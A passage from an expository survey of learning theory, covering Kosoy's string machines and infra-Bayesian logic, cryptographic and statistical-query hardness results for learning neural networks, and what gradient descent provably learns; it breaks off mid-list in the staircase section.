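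Known learning algorithms, such as Ronca and De Giacomo's, take longer to run as an automaton's number of states grows. In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) want a language that measures an automaton by its description for this reason. They note that Krohn and Rhodes's older theory also splits automata into small parts, but that in its current form it covers only finite automata.

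### A box that runs diagrams

A diagram of boxes and wires is a kind of graph, so a transducer can output one. Kosoy adds a box called the *meta-vertex*, which receives a diagram on one wire and data on the others, and runs the diagram on the data.

The meta-vertex makes it possible to test whether two strings x and y are equal, which ordinary boxes with finitely many states cannot do. A box that receives two strings side by side has to reach the same final state whichever it reads first, so it can't compare them symbol by symbol. Instead, one box reads x and writes a chain of new boxes, one for each symbol. The box for the symbol 1 checks that its input starts with 1, removes that symbol and passes on the rest. A last box checks that nothing is left. The meta-vertex then runs this chain on y. If x and y are both 101, the chain reduces y to 01, 1 and then the empty string. If y is 100, the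 third box reports an error. Cataltepe and Kosoy use a similar machine to recognize palindromes. Their first box adds each new box at the front of the chain, so the chain checks the string against its own reverse.

Automata that read several tapes at different speeds also need only one use of the meta-vertex. One transducer simulates a single step of the automaton, and another writes a chain containing one copy of the first for every symbol on the tapes.

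String machines can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if diagrams may write further diagrams without limit. Kosoy's construction uses a row of cells, each of which changes according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Some such rows can carry out any computation. A box applies one step to the row, and an equality test compares the result with the previous row. If they match, the computation is over and another box reads off the answer. Otherwise the machine writes and runs a diagram that repeats the procedure on the new row. That diagram must contain the box that writes it, which is possible only in what Kosoy calls the closed version of the language, where a box can receive a copy of itself as input.

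As with the Solomonoff prior, no general procedure can determine whether a hypothesis in a language this powerful will ever produce an answer. Kosoy avoids this problem by numbering the levels of nesting and letting a meta-vertex run only diagrams of a lower level than its own. Every machine then stops, but it may take far too long. Even without a meta-vertex, a box that doubles a variable at every symbol turns an input of 40 symbols into an output of about a trillion. A second such box, given that output, would produce about 2 to the power of a trillion symbols.

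### Limits on size

Cataltepe and Kosoy prevent this growth by giving every piece of data a size, called its *degree*. The degree of a composed piece is at most the sum of the degrees of its parts. For a string, the degree can be its length. Each variable has a budget ax + b that depends on the box's state, where x is the size of an auxiliary input. After the box has read input of size ℓ, the variable may contain data of size at most a(x + ℓ) + b. A box that doubled a variable at every symbol would need a budget of 2x, then 4x, then 8x. Each doubling would require moving to a state with a larger a, and a box with finitely many states eventually runs out of them.

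The theorems assume that the set of states in which a box can finish is finite, and that a is at least 1 for every variable at the start. Each output of a box then contains at most a fixed number of copies of any auxiliary input, however long the primary input is. If α is the primary input, β₁ to βₙ are the auxiliary inputs and γ is an output, then

$$\deg(\gamma)\ \le\ a\deg(\alpha)+b\max_i\deg(\beta_i)+c$$

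with constants a, b and c that depend only on the box and the output. As a stand-in for running time, Cataltepe and Kosoy add up the sizes of all the primary inputs in the machine. For any fixed machine without a meta-vertex, this sum grows at most in proportion to the size of the machine's inputs. The bound becomes one on actual running time if each box takes time proportional to what it reads.

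The constant of proportionality can still be enormous, since forty boxes in a row that each double their input multiply its length by about a trillion. This matters for machines that build other machines, because the number of boxes then depends on the input. Cataltepe and Kosoy give conditions under which the sum grows only polynomially in the number of boxes, N. Each box may multiply the length of the data by at most a constant factor and add at most polynomially many symbols, and only about log N boxes may have a factor greater than one. With 1,000 boxes, for example, ten may double the data, which multiplies its length by 1,024.

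Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that, without a meta-vertex, finite-state string machines recognize only the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a single finite automaton can recognize. They sketch a proof but do not complete it. The claim can be shown directly for a simple chain, in which one box feeds its output to another that accepts or rejects. To predict the verdict, we only need to track, for each variable of the first box, a function that takes each state of the second box to the state it would reach after reading the variable's contents. If the second box has ten states, there are only 10¹⁰ such functions, so one large automaton can keep track of them as it reads the input. Longer chains can be reduced to one automaton in the same way, starting from the end. If the conjecture holds, composition adds no power over finite automata, but it allows exponentially shorter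 descriptions.

Cataltepe and Kosoy leave three main problems open:

- They lack a size measure for the machines themselves that also limits running time once a meta-vertex is involved. Counting boxes ignores how complicated each box is. Counting the entries in the boxes' tables doesn't help either, since forty doubling boxes have small tables but produce a trillion symbols.
- They have no bound on what machines with a meta-vertex can recognize. They think it likely that these languages are all context-free, a class that includes balanced brackets and palindromes. But this guess appears to be wrong. A box can split a string at a marker, and Kosoy's equality test can compare the two halves, yet the set of strings with two equal halves around a marker is a textbook example of a language that is not context-free.
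- Their results cover only deterministic machines, and most hypotheses about the world need probabilities.

In her original proposal, Kosoy argued that two boxes in a row always amount to a single box of the same kind in the closed version. David Jaz Myers found a mistake in the construction behind this claim. Kosoy acknowledged the error in a note, saying that she had no working replacement but that a change of setting would probably repair it. The theorems of Cataltepe and Kosoy do not depend on the closed version, because they use numbered levels instead.

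### Infra-Bayesian logic

Kosoy's other candidate language is a logic whose statements stand for sets of probability distributions. "A and B" stands for the intersection of the two sets, and "A or B" stands for the smallest convex set that contains both. A entails B if A's set lies inside B's. The propositional version has no negation.

Let A be the hypothesis that the probability of a room behind the robot's door is exactly 0.5, B that it is 0.4, and C that it is 0.8. "B or C" then allows every value from 0.4 to 0.8, so "A and (B or C)" is the same as A. But "(A and B) or (A and C)", which would be equivalent in ordinary logic, joins two contradictions, so no distribution satisfies it.

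*Infra-Bayesian Logic*, an article from the MATS programme that develops the proposal, describes environments this way. A hypothesis is a list of sentences about the initial state and the effects of each action. Together they define a POMDP in which sets of distributions replace single distributions. In one example, a hidden state switches between A and B at every step with a probability that may be anything from 2/3 to 1. After ten steps, the probability that the state is where ten switches would have put it is only guaranteed to be at least (2/3)¹⁰, about 0.017. A prior could give a list of length ℓ a weight proportional to 2^(−2ℓ), which would lead to an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI. Kosoy would let the sentences abbreviate repeated terms, because writing them out in full can make a description exponentially longer, as with the copies of 3 + 4.

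The full logic also allows statements about statements, and nobody has given it a working semantics. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* requires every logical operation to be continuous, so that a small change in the inputs never makes the result jump, but "and" is not continuous. For example, the claims that a quantity equals ½ − 1/i and that it equals ½ + 1/i contradict each other for every i, but in the limit both become the claim that the quantity is ½, and the contradiction disappears. The article describes several attempted repairs. If discontinuous operations are allowed, doing two translations in a row may give a different result from doing the combined translation once. Widening the sets makes "and" continuous, but other requirements then fail. A first-order version on finite sets works and covers all the article's examples. Kosoy has remarked that "and" is continuous for another type of set,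 but that is only one of the conditions a semantics has to meet.

An agent with such a prior has to discard contradictory lists of sentences. In ordinary propositional logic, checking for contradictions is NP-hard. Kosoy conjectures that it takes only polynomial time in the propositional part of her logic if every set comes from linear equations alone. Her evidence comes from a similar problem about subspaces of a vector space, such as lines and planes through the origin. There, "and" is again the intersection, while "or" is the smallest subspace that contains both. She assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1, its dimension as a fraction of the whole space. If A entails B, A's number can't be larger than B's, and the numbers for "A and B" and "A or B" must have the same sum as the numbers for A and B. A linear program can check whether suitable numbers exist. Kosoy conjectured that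 if they exist, the statements are consistent.

This second conjecture is false for real vector spaces. The Fano plane is a pattern of seven points and seven lines in which every line contains three points and any two lines meet in one. Assigning ⅓ to each point and ⅔ to each line satisfies the linear program, but subspaces can form this pattern only over a field where 1 + 1 = 0, which rules out the real numbers. No other algorithm can replace the linear program either. *On the consistency problem for modular lattices and related structures* (Herrmann, Tsukamoto and Ziegler, 2016) proves that consistency is undecidable for subspaces of finite-dimensional vector spaces over fields such as the real numbers. Neither result refutes the conjecture about sets of distributions, because probabilities obey further constraints, but that conjecture has lost its main support.

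### Short descriptions do not make learning easy

No one appears to have published an efficient learning algorithm for either language. For string machines, one difficulty is that even a small automaton can encode the noisy parity problem. A learner that chooses its own inputs can avoid this obstacle by testing one position at a time.

Planning is hard even when the machine is known. A formula with n variables can be encoded as a chain with one box for each clause. Each box has about 2n states. It reads a string of n truth values, passes it on if its clause is true and reports an error otherwise. Running the chain on a given string is quick, but an agent rewarded for finding a string the chain accepts has to solve the satisfiability problem. A prior over all string machines would therefore fail Kosoy's planning requirement even without a meta-vertex.

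## Why neural networks are hard to learn in the worst case

Kosoy conjectures that deep learning already exploits a hypothesis class of the kind she is looking for. That class cannot contain every neural network of polynomial size. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath et al., 2021) points out that such networks can represent every function computable in polynomial time, and some of those functions are infeasible to learn.

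A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

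### Fitting, predicting and training

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to find weights that fit a network with two hidden units to a set of examples. As Abbe and colleagues note, this is true even if such a network produced the labels. But a learner can return a different kind of predictor, which may be much easier to find.

Suppose a hidden rule outputs yes if all the conditions on list A hold, or all those on list B, or all those on list C. Finding three lists that fit the examples is NP-hard. But the rule outputs yes exactly when every triple made of one condition from each list contains at least one that holds. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 200 possible conditions and at most 8 million triples. A learner can start with all of them and cross out every triple in which no condition holds on some "yes" example. The remaining triples soon predict well,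 although they usually don't correspond to any three lists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses rules of this type to warn against treating the hardness of fitting as a limit on every learner.

A much stronger claim is that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict well, even if its predictor can be a larger network, another architecture or any other program. Theorists call this the hardness of *improper* learning, and it is difficult to prove. If a learner must return a small network, that network can encode the solution to an NP-hard problem, but an arbitrary program that predicts well need not contain one. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, therefore think standard complexity assumptions are unlikely to give such results without a dramatic breakthrough. *Computational-Statistical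 Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) does use NP-hardness to derive lower bounds for learning, but only by taking into account the number of examples as well as the running time.

Other theorems apply only to a particular training method, such as gradient descent. They don't rule out that another method would succeed, but some of them have been proved without unproven assumptions.

### Learning to decrypt

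Hardness results for improper learning mostly come from cryptography. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key but look like coin flips to any polynomial-time observer without it. Suppose an algorithm could learn a class that contains these functions. An observer could then train it on half of the labelled examples and test it on the rest. Most predictions would be right if the labels came from the function, but only about half would be if they came from coin flips. The observer could therefore tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness.

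This argument covers networks that can run any fast program. To extend it to simpler networks, theorists needed secret functions that are easier to compute, and Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used decryption. In a toy version of the RSA cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it modulo 33, and the owner of the secret key decrypts by taking the seventh power modulo 33. The message 4 becomes 31, and 31⁷ modulo 33 is 4. Anyone can also produce labelled examples by encrypting messages of their choice and labelling each ciphertext with the last bit of its message. The ciphertext 31 gets the label 0, because 4 is even, and 26, the encryption of 5, gets the label 1. An algorithm that learned to predict these labels would read the last bit of new messages without the key. For real RSA, with numbers hundreds of digits long, that is known to be as hard as decrypting the whole message.

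Computing a large power takes many steps, so Kearns and Valiant moved some of the computation into the input. If each example lists y, y², y⁴ and so on, all modulo 33, decryption only has to multiply the right ones. For y = 31, the list is 31, 4, 16, and the product leaves remainder 4. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, explains that this makes the input longer but the decryption circuit much simpler. A network with a constant number of layers can then perform the decryption. The survey also reports that Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov extended the method to learners that choose their own inputs, using cryptosystems that stay secure even when an attacker can ask for the decryption of chosen messages.

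Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that networks with just one hidden layer are hard to learn, assuming that it is hard to find a nearly shortest vector between two points of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Their proof uses lattice-based cryptosystems whose decryption can be computed with nᵋ threshold units, where n is the number of inputs and ε is any positive constant. The inputs in the proof are still ciphertexts, which look nothing like the data people usually train networks on.

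### From ciphertexts to Gaussian inputs

Daniely and Vardi start from a generator with n secret bits. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to k of the secret bits, at randomly chosen positions. They assume that, for a suitable constant k and a suitable rule, polynomially many of these outputs look random even to an observer who knows which positions each one used. Each training example is a list of positions, labelled with the corresponding output bit. An algorithm that learned to predict the labels would again distinguish the outputs from coin flips.

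Each label depends on so few bits that a small network with one hidden layer can compute it, and the number of units can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. But the constants are large. For a rule proposed by Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett, producing n² outputs requires k to be at least 83, and writing the rule out case by case takes about 5 × 10²⁴ cases. Daniely and Vardi assume that this rule is secure and derive a lower bound on learning time of order n^(βu) for a network with a fixed number u of hidden units, where β is a constant. Under a conjecture of Applebaum and Lovett, β can be 1/21. Learning a network of 100 units then takes time of order at least n^4.8, but for 21 units the bound is no more than the time needed to read one example.

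The same method applies to finite automata. Daniely and Vardi prove that no efficient algorithm can predict the output of automata with nᵋ states noticeably better than chance, even when the strings are uniformly random and the labels are correct. A learner for string machines therefore faces this obstacle, as well as noisy parity, if it cannot choose its inputs.

The most studied natural distribution is the standard Gaussian, in which each input is an independent normally distributed number. Daniely and Vardi convert examples made of bits into Gaussian ones:

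1. Replace each bit with +1 or −1, and multiply it by the absolute value of a fresh normal random number. The result is exactly Gaussian, and its signs still carry the bits.
2. Let the first layers of the network recover the signs. ReLU networks are continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1, so they use a steep ramp, which is wrong only for inputs close to zero.
3. Subtract a penalty that forces the output to zero whenever some input is that close to zero.

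An attacker can compute the penalty without knowing the secret, so they can convert any set of bit examples into Gaussian ones and pass them to the learner. The conversion adds layers, and the result covers networks with three hidden layers.

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) use one fewer layer by choosing functions that depend on the bits only through a single whole number of moderate size. They assume that it is hard to solve *learning with rounding*, a problem in which each label is a sum of the inputs with secret weights, taken modulo q and rounded to one of p levels. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks of some larger constant depth are hard to learn even when the learner may ask for the network's output on any input.

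Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a hardness result for networks with a single hidden layer when the labels contain a little noise. Their target function is a regular wave along one secret direction, and ReLU units can reproduce a zigzag wave exactly over any bounded range. If a polynomial-time learner could do even slightly better than always guessing the average, there would be a fast quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest lattice vectors. The noise can be smaller than any chosen power of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. Li and colleagues leave open the case of exponentially small noise. Known lattice methods can learn some similar functions at that noise level, but they fail when the noise is larger.

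| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Label noise | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | A constant number | Ciphertexts | None | Breaking RSA or factoring |
| Klivans and Sherstov | 1 | Ciphertexts | None | Finding short lattice vectors |
| Daniely and Vardi | 1 | Encoded lists of positions | None | Telling a local generator from coin flips |
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | Gaussian | None | The same |
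| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | None | Learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | Finding short lattice vectors |

### Parities and statistical queries

Many learning algorithms use their data only to estimate averages. Michael Kearns's *statistical-query* model describes such algorithms. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives some number within a tolerance τ of the function's true average. Estimating an average to within τ from data takes about 1/τ² examples, so an efficient learner cannot rely on an exponentially small tolerance.

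No algorithm in this model can learn parities efficiently, even when all the labels are correct. To prove this, let the inputs be random strings of n bits. For a set S of positions, let χ_S(x) be +1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. For two different sets S and T, the product χ_S·χ_T is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of them. This product is +1 as often as −1, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated.

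Since a label is either +1 or −1, any query has the form φ(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x), where h lies between −1 and 1. If the secret set is S, the true average is

$$\mathbb{E}[g]+c_S,\qquad c_S=\mathbb{E}[h\,\chi_S]$$

Only c_S depends on the secret. Because the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\sum_S c_S^2=\mathbb{E}[h^2]\le 1$$

So at most 1/τ² sets can have |c_S| > τ. For all the others, E[g] is an allowed answer, and it gives no information about which of them is the secret. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² sets out of 2ⁿ. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, that is a million out of about 10³⁰, so the learner may need about 10²⁴ queries.

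The same reasoning applies to any class with many nearly uncorrelated members. The class's statistical-query dimension is roughly the size of its largest set of nearly uncorrelated members. For parities of exactly five out of 100 positions, this dimension is about 75 million.

This lower bound requires no unproven assumption, but it does not apply to every algorithm. Without noise, a learner that sees individual examples can find the secret by solving linear equations. Even with noise, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman learn parities in time 2^(O(n/log n)) (cited in *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*, 2026), less than the 2^(Ω(n)) queries that the statistical-query model requires.

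### Networks with one hidden layer

Full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the data, fits the statistical-query model well. If the error is the squared difference between the network's output h(x) and the label y, the gradient for one example is

$$\nabla(h-y)^2=2h\,\nabla h-2y\,\nabla h$$

The first term doesn't involve the label, and the average of the second is a correlation between the label and a function of the input. Gradient descent on squared error therefore needs only *correlational* queries.

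In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020), Goel, Gollakota and colleagues build a family of networks that each depend on k of the n inputs. Each network has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to its k inputs. A unit's output is added or subtracted depending on whether its number of minus signs is even or odd. Networks that use different sets of k inputs are uncorrelated on Gaussian inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, so that k = 10, the family has about 2.6 × 10²³ members. For m hidden units, a correlational learner needs n^(Ω(log m)) queries, unless its tolerance is as small as n^(−Ω(log m)).

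Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues independently proved a stronger bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020). They hide a two-dimensional pattern in a random plane of d-dimensional space and choose the pattern so that simple averages contain no information about the plane. For k hidden units, a correlational learner needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. These patterns require units whose contributions cancel. When all the output weights are positive, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for small k.

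General statistical queries can do more than correlational ones when labels are real numbers. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes observed that if any two functions in a class almost never take the same value, a single exact example identifies the target. A learner can then number the functions and use queries to find the target's number one bit at a time. Chen and colleagues prevent this by using networks that agree with each other on a substantial share of inputs. For networks with two hidden layers, they prove that every statistical-query learner needs more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial.

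### What gradient descent inherits

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a matching negative result for full-batch gradient descent with a little random noise in each update. For large n, no polynomial-size network trained this way for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps can predict a random parity with accuracy above ½ + 2^(−n/10), whatever its architecture and starting weights. (The step size and the gradients must also stay below 2^(n/10).) The noise may be exponentially small, and adding it to the labels would make no practical difference. It matters in the updates because averaging over all the examples cancels nearly everything in the gradient that depends on the secret parity.

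Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each example or small batch. Abbe and Sandon show that SGD on single examples can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn. They design a network that runs a chosen learning algorithm, using some of its weights as memory. Each update stores information from the latest example in those weights, and the rest of the network carries out the algorithm's next steps. Such a network can therefore learn parities. Its starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise. But nobody would train such a network in practice, since its designer has to build the learning algorithm into it.

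Abbe and colleagues later showed that which case applies depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. If the computer rounds gradients to a precision ρ, SGD can emulate every efficient learner with batches smaller than 1/(8ρ), but is no stronger than statistical queries once the batch is much larger than log(n)/ρ². With a precision of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, emulation works for batches of up to 127 examples, and the statistical-query limit applies only to batches of many millions. Ordinary training often uses batches too small for statistical-query bounds to strictly apply.

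Nobody has an unconditional lower bound for SGD on arbitrary networks because, as Goel and colleagues note, such a bound would prove that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a small circuit that fits the data, and SGD could emulate that algorithm.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) avoids the difficulty by restricting the network instead of adding noise to the gradients. The targets depend on only a few hidden directions of a d-dimensional input. Each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input to the first-layer weights. If the gradients carry little information about the hidden directions and rare large updates don't dominate, the weights move almost like a random walk. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between such a walk and one hidden direction is typically about 0.01, so the network learns almost nothing.

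For targets that oscillate along a hidden direction, Barzilai and Shamir prove that ordinary SGD on networks with two layers of weights needs more than polynomially many examples. For other targets, the number depends on the information exponent k*, the lowest degree at which a polynomial in the hidden directions correlates with the target. If k* is at least 2, SGD needs on the order of d^(k*−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. For d = 1,000 and k* = 4, this is about a billion. They also give examples, such as estimating the mean of a random matrix, where SGD does better than statistical-query bounds imply.

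*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses the statistical-query dimension to derive a lower bound on network size. A network with about k hidden units can represent a parity of k input positions once those positions are known. But for a fixed k above 2, the learners the paper covers can find the positions from noisy gradients only if the network's initial width grows polynomially with the number of inputs. In a narrower network, the learner receives the same gradients whichever positions determine the parity.

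### Natural data

If a class is hard to learn in the worst case, no efficient learner succeeds on all its members. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that this means efficient learning has to rely on some property of the data, not that practical networks are unlearnable. However, the hard functions are common within their own families. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* points out that cryptographic proofs give a distribution of functions that are hard on average, because almost any random key produces a hard function.

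Assuming that the weights aren't chosen adversarially isn't enough to make learning tractable either. In an earlier paper, Daniely and Vardi proved, under an assumption about random satisfiability problems, that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even when their weights come from some natural random distributions. That proof uses specially constructed inputs, while the theorems about Gaussian inputs use specially constructed weights. Chen and colleagues mention lower bounds for correlational learners that need neither. In these, the networks have random weights and slightly more than log n layers, and the inputs are uniform over half of all bit strings. If photographs and sentences are easier to learn from than the outputs of a random deep network, they must have some structure that those outputs lack, but the hardness theorems don't identify it.

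Natural data may also contain more than inputs and final answers. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies functions that repeatedly apply the same simple threshold rule to the text produced so far. Learning such a function from questions and final answers alone is as hard as breaking a cryptosystem. Learning becomes easy if the examples also show the intermediate steps and those steps all come from the same procedure.

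## Function classes that gradient descent learns efficiently

Since no efficient learner succeeds on every small network, theorists have looked for narrower classes of functions that gradient descent provably learns. Extremely wide networks are the easiest to analyse, because training them amounts to linear regression.

### The neural tangent kernel

A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

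where w_i contains the input weights of unit i, a_i is its output weight and σ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. With very many units, tiny changes to all the weights add up to a large change in the output, so training barely moves any single weight. A first-order expansion around the random starting weights is then accurate:

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_i \Delta a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)+\sum_i a_i\,(\Delta w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)$$

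Here f₀ is the untrained network, Δ marks the changes that training makes, and all other weights have their starting values. The expression is nonlinear in x but linear in the changes, so minimizing squared error over the changes is ordinary linear regression, in which every local minimum is a global minimum.

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a gradient step on example x′ changes the output at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the hidden layers widen without limit, K approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training. The error then splits into components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. If two components have rates 1 and 0.01, after 5 units of time the first has fallen to 0.7 per cent of its initial size, while the second is still at 95 per cent. For inputs of length 1 and any non-polynomial activation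 function, Jacot and colleagues showed that all the rates are positive, so the network eventually fits its training data. Finding weights that fit is NP-hard for a network with two hidden units but easy for one with enough hidden units.

Good prediction takes much more data. A wide enough network predicts about as well as regression with its limiting kernel (*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024). In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out how well kernel regression predicts when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. With noticeably fewer than dᵏ samples, no method whose kernel treats all directions alike can do better than the best polynomial of degree k − 1. With slightly more than dᵏ, kernel regression also fits the degree-k part of the target. The tangent kernel of a fully connected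 network treats all directions alike at any depth, so extra layers don't help in this regime.

For d = 1,000 and k = 3, dᵏ is a billion. There are about 167 million different products of three coordinates, and the kernel does not favor any combination of them. The learner needs this much data even if the target is a cubic function of a single direction, which takes only about a thousand numbers to describe.

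Ghorbani and colleagues tested a linearized network on the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates, in 30 and 50 dimensions, and it did no better than a constant guess. A network of the same form did much better when they chose its first-layer weights to suit the target. Training in the tangent-kernel regime can't produce such weights, because the first layer hardly changes.

### Searching for one direction

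The simplest target for which training the first layer helps depends on one hidden direction, with y = f(θ·x) plus noise for an unknown unit vector θ. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, study a learner that knows f and adjusts a unit vector w to reduce the squared error, using online SGD, which uses each example only once. The learner succeeds when the overlap m = w·θ reaches 1. In d dimensions, a random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1,000.

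For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite polynomials show how hard the search is. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, where z = θ·x. Like parities of random bits, they are uncorrelated with one another. If u_j is the coefficient of f on the j-th polynomial, scaled to have mean square 1, the expected error is

$$2\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-m^j)+\text{noise}$$

With one hidden direction, the information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which u_j is nonzero. It is the lowest power of m in the error, so it determines how flat the error is near the starting point.

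For f(z) = z² − 1, the error without noise is 4(1 − m²), so k = 2. For f(z) = z³ − 3z, it is 12(1 − m³), so k = 3. At m = 0.03 the slopes are 0.24 and 0.03, and the cubic's slope becomes smaller relative to the quadratic's as d grows. A small change to the target can remove the difficulty. For example, adding 3z, a multiple of the first Hermite polynomial, to z³ − 3z gives z³, which has information exponent 1.

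A rough calculation gives the number of samples for k ≥ 3. With step size η, each step adds about ηm^(k−1) to the overlap, so climbing from 1/√d takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps. Over T steps, the noise from individual examples adds up to about η√T, which must stay below 1/√d. The largest step size this allows gives T of order d^(k−1). Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online SGD needs this many samples and that this many are enough up to logarithmic factors. For k = 1 the number is of order d, and for k = 2 it is d log d, up to another logarithmic factor.

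In 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent therefore needs about a million samples to learn z³ − 3z, ignoring constants, while a kernel method needs about a billion. Gradient descent uses nearly all of its million samples to reach the first noticeable overlap. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million samples to learn this target from a random start, but only 1.5 million when they started with an overlap of m = 0.5.

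Knowing f helps the learner. If it tries to fit z² − 1 with a linear function, the expected error doesn't depend on w, so w drifts randomly.

### Reused data and transformed labels

Gradient descent with squared error and fresh examples is limited to correlational queries. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) report in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that for k ≥ 2 every efficient method with this limitation needs at least order d^(k/2) samples. Wide three-layer networks can learn with that order of samples.

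A learner can do better by changing the labels first. The value of z³ − 3z exceeds 2 exactly when z does. Suppose the learner replaces each label above 2 with 1, each label below −2 with −1, and all others with 0. The new label is positively correlated with z, so the information exponent drops from 3 to 1. The average of the inputs, each multiplied by its new label, then points roughly along θ. In 1,000 dimensions, 39,000 noise-free examples give this average a cosine of about 0.95 with θ, and the number needed for this accuracy grows only in proportion to d.

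The *generative exponent* k* is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Equivalently, it is the smallest k for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,h_k(z)\mid y\,]$$

is not zero for every y, where h_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. Polynomial targets all have k* = 1 except the even ones, such as z² − 1, which have k* = 2. The function z²·exp(−z²) has k* = 4. The two exponents can be very far apart. If y is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero whatever z is, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the labels makes their average proportional to z², so k* is 2.

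Damian and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms need on the order of d^(k*/2) samples when k* is at least 2. If a widely used conjecture about low-degree polynomials is true, the bound applies to all polynomial-time algorithms on noisy problems of this type. They also give an algorithm that matches the bound. It transforms the labels, estimates the direction from averages over the data, and then refines the estimate. Exhaustive search needs only on the order of d samples, so there is a computational-statistical gap whenever k* is above 2. For z²·exp(−z²) in 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, their algorithm needs a million samples and exhaustive search needs a thousand.

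Gradient descent can implicitly transform labels by using an example twice. The first step adds a multiple of y·x to a unit's weights. When the same x is used again, the unit's weighted sum has shifted by an amount proportional to y, and the activation function turns this shift into a nonlinear function of y. According to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), two passes over each batch are enough to overcome the limit set by the information exponent for a broad class of targets, although some symmetric functions remain hard. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) is one of the papers credited with showing that the generative exponent replaces the information exponent when SGD reuses samples.

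A different loss function can have a similar effect. The gradient of the absolute error depends only on whether the prediction is too high or too low. If the network's output starts near zero, the gradient therefore depends on the label only through its sign. The sign of z³ − 3z has a correlation of about −0.44 with z, so the signal appears at the first power of m.

A low exponent doesn't guarantee that learning needs few resources, because the exponents describe growth with d and leave out constants. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that large gaps can appear even in seemingly favourable cases when the labels are very noisy.

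### Staircases

Now let the inputs be d independent bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target depend on three of them. The learner doesn't know which three. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3$$

Two target functions each depend on three of d input bits. The first is a sum of several terms, and the second is the parity of the three bits. A method that is linear in fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs order d³ samples to learn either target if it has to work for every choice of three positions. SGD learns the first much faster because each term helps it find the next.

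To see why, suppose the network's output starts near zero. The gradient then changes a unit's weight w_i on bit x_i at a rate proportional to the average of y·x_i·σ′(w·x). For the staircase, training goes through the bits in order:

1. The label is correlated with x₁, so w₁ starts to grow at once.
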